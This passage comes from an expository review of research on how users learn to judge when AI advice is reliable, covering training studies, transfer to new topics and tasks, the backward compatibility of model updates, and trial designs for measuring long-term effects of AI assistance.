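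Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) did look at decisions in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so students could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The study had no untaught group, so it can't show whether the lecture reduced the number who got worse.

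Teachers can also have students compare a chatbot's answer with other sources. Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, offers a 60-minute lesson on lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its claims. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* proposes that students test an AI's explanation of how a drug works instead of just collecting it. These exercises give novices an independent reference, which they otherwise lack. Yet the learners who reported so few chatbot errors also had access to a textbook, so a lesson probably has to build the habit of checking and teach students which claims to check.

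Teachers can also plant mistakes, but how they do so matters. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool with which pupils configure their own chatbots. A second model grades each configuration for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade is low, the system rewrites the chatbot's reply so that it stays fluent but becomes materially wrong, and nothing on the screen reveals the change. This lets pupils encounter a convincing error safely. But the planted errors stop once the configuration is good enough, so a pupil could reasonably conclude that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer. Planting errors at random, as in the reliance drills proposed for workplaces, would avoid teaching pupils this.

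### Subject knowledge or AI literacy?

If detecting errors depends on having something to check an answer against, subject knowledge should matter more than knowledge about AI. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a supporting study in *Nature Medicine*, in which participants diagnosed skin conditions from images with AI help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice, and those with more clinical experience were more resistant to it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

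Expertise protects only partly against AI errors. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan scored 14 points lower on written cases when they were given flawed advice. People who know enough to solve a problem may also fail to check the AI's answer. The Estonian students, for example, accepted wrong answers to puzzles written for much younger children.

Students can catch AI errors well without AI training if they know the subject and someone asks them to judge the answers. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic physics questions to 38 engineering students, all of whom had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but also 21% of the right ones. Those who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (ρ = −0.36),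 which suggests that familiarity with chatbots does not make up for a weak knowledge of physics, though the correlation is fragile because it rests on only four questions and 38 volunteers.

The best evidence that AI literacy helps comes from a study that tested students' literacy instead of asking them to rate it. The Debrief reports that students took a 20-question test called GLAT, then used a GPT-4o chatbot to analyse visual data from a simulated healthcare setting. High scorers did better on the task even after the researchers accounted for knowledge of visual analytics. Students who rated themselves highly but scored poorly on the test struggled to extract useful information or identify errors in the chatbot's replies. Overall performance also depends on asking good questions, so subject knowledge could still matter more for noticing a false claim. To compare the two, researchers would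 have to test the same students' subject knowledge, AI literacy and ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Supervisors can supply knowledge that novices lack. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares Teng and colleagues' trial with a year-long study by Xin and colleagues, in which 372 senior medical students used AI under experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why AI seemed to help in Xin's study and harm in Teng's. But the studies also measured different outcomes, with Xin and colleagues using questionnaires and Teng and colleagues counting right answers. The supervised students may therefore have become better at catching errors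 or only more confident that they could.

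## Does the learning carry over to new tasks and new models, and does it last?

A lesson about an AI is useful only if it still holds when the user needs it. Suppose the gardener learns from a tutorial that her plant app often misidentifies beech seedlings. She may then photograph another beech seedling, which is a new case of the same kind, or a mushroom, which is a kind of case the tutorial never covered. She may also ask the app to do a different task, such as working out why a rose has black spots on its leaves, or the developer may replace the model behind the app. Any of this may happen a year later, when she has half forgotten the tutorial.

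Most of the training experiments described so far tested people on new cases of a familiar kind, with the same AI, within an hour or two. There is much less evidence on whether the learning carries over to new tasks or a different AI, or whether it lasts longer than that.

### Topics that no lesson covered

In the 2021 tutorial experiment, Mozannar and colleagues gave workers lessons on nine of the AI's eleven topics, so the test included questions on two topics the lessons had not covered. Their model of the learner predicts that lessons will make no difference on those two topics, because the user falls back on the rule she already had.

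The table shows the F1 scores. Only the workers without lessons could see the AI's answers during the test.

| | Taught topics, with lessons | Taught topics, no lessons | Untaught topics, with lessons | Untaught topics, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 56.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Questions workers answered themselves | 63.7 | 54.4 | 96.1 | 85.0 |
| Questions workers left to the AI | 51.4 | 57.8 | 43.0 | 56.7 |
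| Share of questions left to the AI | 56% | 49% | 47% | 43% |

Both groups scored higher on the two untaught topics than on the taught ones. Even workers who had no lessons did so, so the untaught questions were probably easier. Transfer is better judged by comparing the two groups on the untaught topics, where workers with lessons scored 70.9 and workers without scored 72.9. Judging by the overall averages, only about one question in ten came from an untaught topic, or roughly 75 answers per group. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about 17 points worse with lessons to 13 points better. The result fits the prediction of no transfer, but it also fits a substantial benefit or harm.

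When workers who had lessons left a question to the AI, they scored about eight points lower on untaught topics than on taught ones, while workers without lessons scored about the same on both. This suggests that the lessons helped only on the topics they covered, but the difference is also well within the range of chance.

### Recognising that no lesson applies

Ideally, users should notice when their lessons don't cover a case. Stringham and colleagues tested this with the questions that matched none of their descriptions of GPT-3.5. During practice, participants got feedback on "uncertain" answers as well as on decisions to use or avoid the AI.

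Scores on the unmatched questions rose from 0% to 63%. Stringham and colleagues interpret the 63% as the share of answers in which people recognised that no description applied, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people got much better at foreseeing the AI's failures. Picking at random among the three options would give a score of 33%, so participants learned something about the limits of their lessons, but in more than a third of their answers they still treated a question as covered when it wasn't.

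They also applied lessons to related subjects, as with the sociology description and moral scenarios. After the warning about mathematics, predictions that the model would succeed fell from 7 to 2 in machine learning and from 16 to 10 in high-school statistics. In high-school computer science, which was not obviously related to any of the descriptions, their accuracy stayed at 33%.

It was sometimes sensible to extend the descriptions this way. The questions came from MMLU, an exam that classes high-school statistics as mathematics, and GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the questions wrong in every mathematics subject. Participants who became warier of GPT-3.5 on statistics were following a reasonable rule, and they may have scored badly because the study used only a few statistics questions. In business ethics, which none of the descriptions mentioned, the share of correct predictions rose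 from 67% to 83%.

People seem to extend a lesson to whatever looks similar to them, so a designer has to teach where it doesn't apply as well as where it does. The 2021 tutorial tried this by showing a case just outside each region. A written lesson could add a sentence such as "this does not apply to questions about ethics". The experiments have not isolated the effect of either method.

### When the cases change

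In the 2021 experiment, the two missing topics were new to the workers, but this did not affect how the AI behaved on them. In ordinary use, cases may also come to differ from those the developer used to train and test the AI. When that happens, how useful a user's knowledge is depends on what has changed.

In the earlier example, a person is right 80% of the time, and an AI is right on 95% of cases in its strong area and 50% in its weak area. If the weak area grows from a fifth to half of all cases, the AI's overall accuracy falls from 86% to 72.5%. A user who knows only the old figure and always follows the AI will now do worse than she would alone. A user who knows which cases are weak will score 87.5% by answering those herself, because what she learned about the AI is still true.

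Now suppose the mix of cases stays the same, but a hospital buys a new camera and the AI's accuracy in its strong area falls from 95% to 70%. The user who learned the regions keeps following the AI there and scores 72%, eight points lower than she would alone. What she learned is no longer true, and she can't discover this without new feedback.

The user's own accuracy can change too. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a clinic with far more patients than usual, which may affect how well its experts decide. Suppose a doctor is right on 85% of one kind of case and the AI on 80%, so a tutorial advises her to decide alone. If her accuracy drops to 70% on a very busy night, following that advice would make her ten percentage points less accurate than relying on the AI.

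Mozannar and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to leave the final decision with a person, who may notice unexpected errors and adapt. They did not test whether people do so, and none of the training experiments described so far changed the AI's accuracy between the lesson and the test.

### From one task to another

People also have to guess how an AI will do on tasks they have never given it. Stringham and colleagues suggest that users who see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably but wrongly assume that it won't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. The arithmetic example may not hold for the newest models, but people can reason the same way about other tasks.

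With people, the inference from one skill to another usually works. Suppose that 95% of people who can solve a differential equation can also convert a recipe from cups to grams. Someone who sees a colleague solve the equation can then trust him with the recipe. But if a chatbot that solves the equation converts the recipe correctly only 70% of the time, the same inference overstates its reliability by 25 percentage points. The user is right that the chatbot can solve the equation, but her belief about how the two skills go together is based on what she knows of people. The consultants who followed GPT-4's advice on a business problem beyond its ability may have made this mistake, since the model did well on other consulting tasks.

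A direct test would be to teach people about an AI on one task and then measure how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones on another. Some lessons should carry over better than others. "It fails on seedlings" is no help in diagnosing plant diseases, but "look up any answer that would make you dig something up" applies to both tasks. A gardener who follows the more general rule still doesn't know which answers are most likely to be wrong, so she has to check more of them.

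### When the developer updates the AI

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users less successful. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about them.

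The researchers tested the idea with the factory-line game described earlier. Workers again earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI, Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. They inspected 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the 75th.

For one group of workers, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. For a second, it failed on only some of those objects, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Workers earned more after updates that added no new errors. Those whose update added new errors earned less than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

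The payoffs show why. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and the old Marvin fails on all of those and no others. The table shows what a worker would earn per 100 objects.

| Marvin's errors | Accuracy | Worker still uses the old rule | Worker has learned the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 blue squares (no update) | 80% | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Only the 15 small blue squares | 85% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
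| Only 15 large red circles | 85% | $0.20 | $3.40 |

In the last row, a worker with the old rule accepts 80 answers. She earns $2.60 on the 65 that are right and loses $2.40 on the 15 that are wrong. Compared with the old Marvin, she loses about 3 cents on each object she handles with the outdated rule and gains only 0.2 cents on each object after she has relearned. If relearning takes 20 objects, she needs another 300 to make up the loss.

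The game gave workers only 75 objects after the update, so in this example a worker who used the old rule on five of them would end up worse off. The short game and the heavy penalty made it very likely that an update with new errors would lower workers' scores. Over thousands of objects, the more accurate Marvin would leave workers better off, unless another such update came first.

### Measuring and reducing the disruption

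Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. They call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the AI is still right on every case where she trusted it and it was right before. Developers with many users can't track what each one believes, so the researchers also propose a score that depends only on the two versions:

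compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the table, the update that leaves errors only on small blue squares scores 80 ÷ 80, or 100%, and the one that moves the errors to red circles scores 65 ÷ 80, or 81%.

A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee that what users have learned still applies to the new version. Suppose the doctor's hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are elderly, and all 20 of the new version's errors fall on elderly patients. The new version is right about only 80% of elderly patients, the group on which she trusts it most. Yet its compatibility score is at least 930 ÷ 950, or 98%. To detect this problem, a developer would have to calculate the score separately for each group that users have learned about.

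The definition also leaves out cases where the user distrusted the AI, so it covers only misplaced trust. Suppose a tutorial taught an accountant to override a chatbot on a type of tax question where it was right 40% of the time and she was right 70% of the time. If a new version gets 95% of those questions right, the update counts as fully compatible. But if she keeps overriding the chatbot, her accuracy will be 25 percentage points lower than if she accepted its answers. When models improve quickly, outdated distrust could reduce users' accuracy more than new errors do.

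An AI retrained in the ordinary way can get cases wrong that it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, then replaced each with a model trained on 5,000. Each new model ranked cases better than the old one, but the compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, were between 40% and 76%. The lowest score, for one of the two models of hospital deaths, is surprising, because if the old model had been right on 80% of cases, the new one would have to be wrong on at least 48%. The researchers report how well the models rank cases but not how often they are right, so it is hard to translate the scores into errors a user would meet.

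Their remedy is to change what the training process penalises:

new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on the cases that the old model got right

If λ is 0, the developer trains the model as usual. If λ is 1, training penalizes an error twice as heavily if the old model got that case right. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. The researchers add that users would need less retraining if developers combined compatible updates with an explanation of what had changed.

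*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, tailors updates to individual users to try to get a better trade-off. The results were very uneven. One version of the method did 72% better than the standard approach for one user in the data and 21% worse for another.

### Learning about a model that will soon be replaced

These experiments used simple classifiers that a developer can retrain with an extra penalty. With chatbots, users often move to a model that behaves quite differently. On school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found one group worth teaching for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5. On the same problems, three versions of Anthropic's Claude had four, seven and seven. A lesson written for one of these models would leave out some of another model's weaknesses or warn users about weaknesses that the other model doesn't have.

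In 2026 the leading developers have been releasing new models every few months, which is fast compared with the time people need to learn a model's weaknesses from experience. By the earlier arithmetic on rare failures, a user who finds out whether the model was right in one case out of ten needs about 2,080 cases to have a good chance of seeing three failures from one typical error region. At ten cases a working day, that takes about ten months. If she found out in every case, it would still take a month.

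Written lessons are quicker to replace. Cabrera and colleagues suggested that developers revise their descriptions of an AI's weaknesses whenever they update it. Stringham and colleagues consider automated discovery of weaknesses essential for keeping up with changing models, but in their own tests the automatic methods often described known weaknesses imprecisely. An organisation could give itself time by keeping staff on the old version until it has tested the new one on the cases covered in the staff's training.

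What a user learns about herself still applies when the model changes. If the accountant has learned that she gets about 70% of a certain type of question right, she can use that figure with any chatbot, but she still has to find out how accurate the new one is.

### Tests after days or months

Of the training experiments described so far, only the French school study clearly held the test on a later day, two days after the lesson. None compared trained and untrained people weeks or months later.

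The tutorial studies were much shorter. In the 2021 experiment, workers spent about 20 minutes on the lessons and test combined, and the rules they had written stayed on the screen. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study finished within 75 minutes. The best sign that a habit can outlast the experience that prompted it comes from the simulated control room, where students kept checking the aid after their trust in it had returned, but that session lasted two hours at most.

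Trials of AI assistance in general have the same gap. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 trials, published from 2023 to mid-2026, that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the help stopped. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and first classification, and one researcher corrected its entries. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. The 51 trials are not delayed tests of training, so they can't fill the gap in the training studies.

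### Separating first use from long use

Wang and Baiocchi propose that researchers measure four effects instead of one. Suppose that six months into a trial, doctors who have never had an AI are right on 70% of cases, and doctors who have had one throughout are right on 76%. Doctors who get the AI for the first time that day are right on 68%, and doctors who have just lost it after six months are right on 66%.

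| Effect | What it compares | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Constant use with no use | +6 points |
| Immediate | First use with no use | −2 points |
| Habituation | Constant use with first use | +8 points |
| Skilling | Use that has just ended with no use | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the six-point gain would leave out the doctors' poor start and their worse performance without the AI. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people needed time to learn to use the system, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before real cases. If the benefit fades with use, they suggest regular refresher training.

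A fading benefit can mean that people have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Researchers who record people's first answers could also compare hit rates and false alarm rates over time. Both rates rise if people accept more of the advice and fall if they ignore it.

To estimate all four effects, the researchers propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some participants always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at randomly assigned times, and the rest lose it at randomly assigned times. A common simpler design shows AI advice on a random half of each person's cases, so everyone gets only half the usual practice with it. Wang and Baiocchi model how people learn which advice to accept. If full practice would eventually make decisions 20 points more accurate through this learning, the simpler design would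 understate the benefit by 10 points in a long trial under their model.

The new design needs a larger sample. When full practice added 10 points in their simulations, it took about 260 decision-makers for the new design to estimate the average overall effect more accurately than the simpler one. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

This design varies access to the AI, so it doesn't directly show how long a lesson lasts. Researchers could adapt it by varying the date of the lesson. For example, an employer could teach one group of staff six months before a test, another a month before and a third the day before, leave a fourth untaught, and give all four the same cases on the same day. If discrimination is lower in the groups taught earlier, people are forgetting the lesson.

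Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial, but note that large language models can change their behaviour as they gather information about a user. In a six-month trial of a commercial chatbot, the developer might also replace the model before the test. If so, the employer could test half of each group on the old version and half on the new one. Comparing the groups on the old version would show how much staff had forgotten, and comparing the two halves of each group would show how far their knowledge carried over to the new model.
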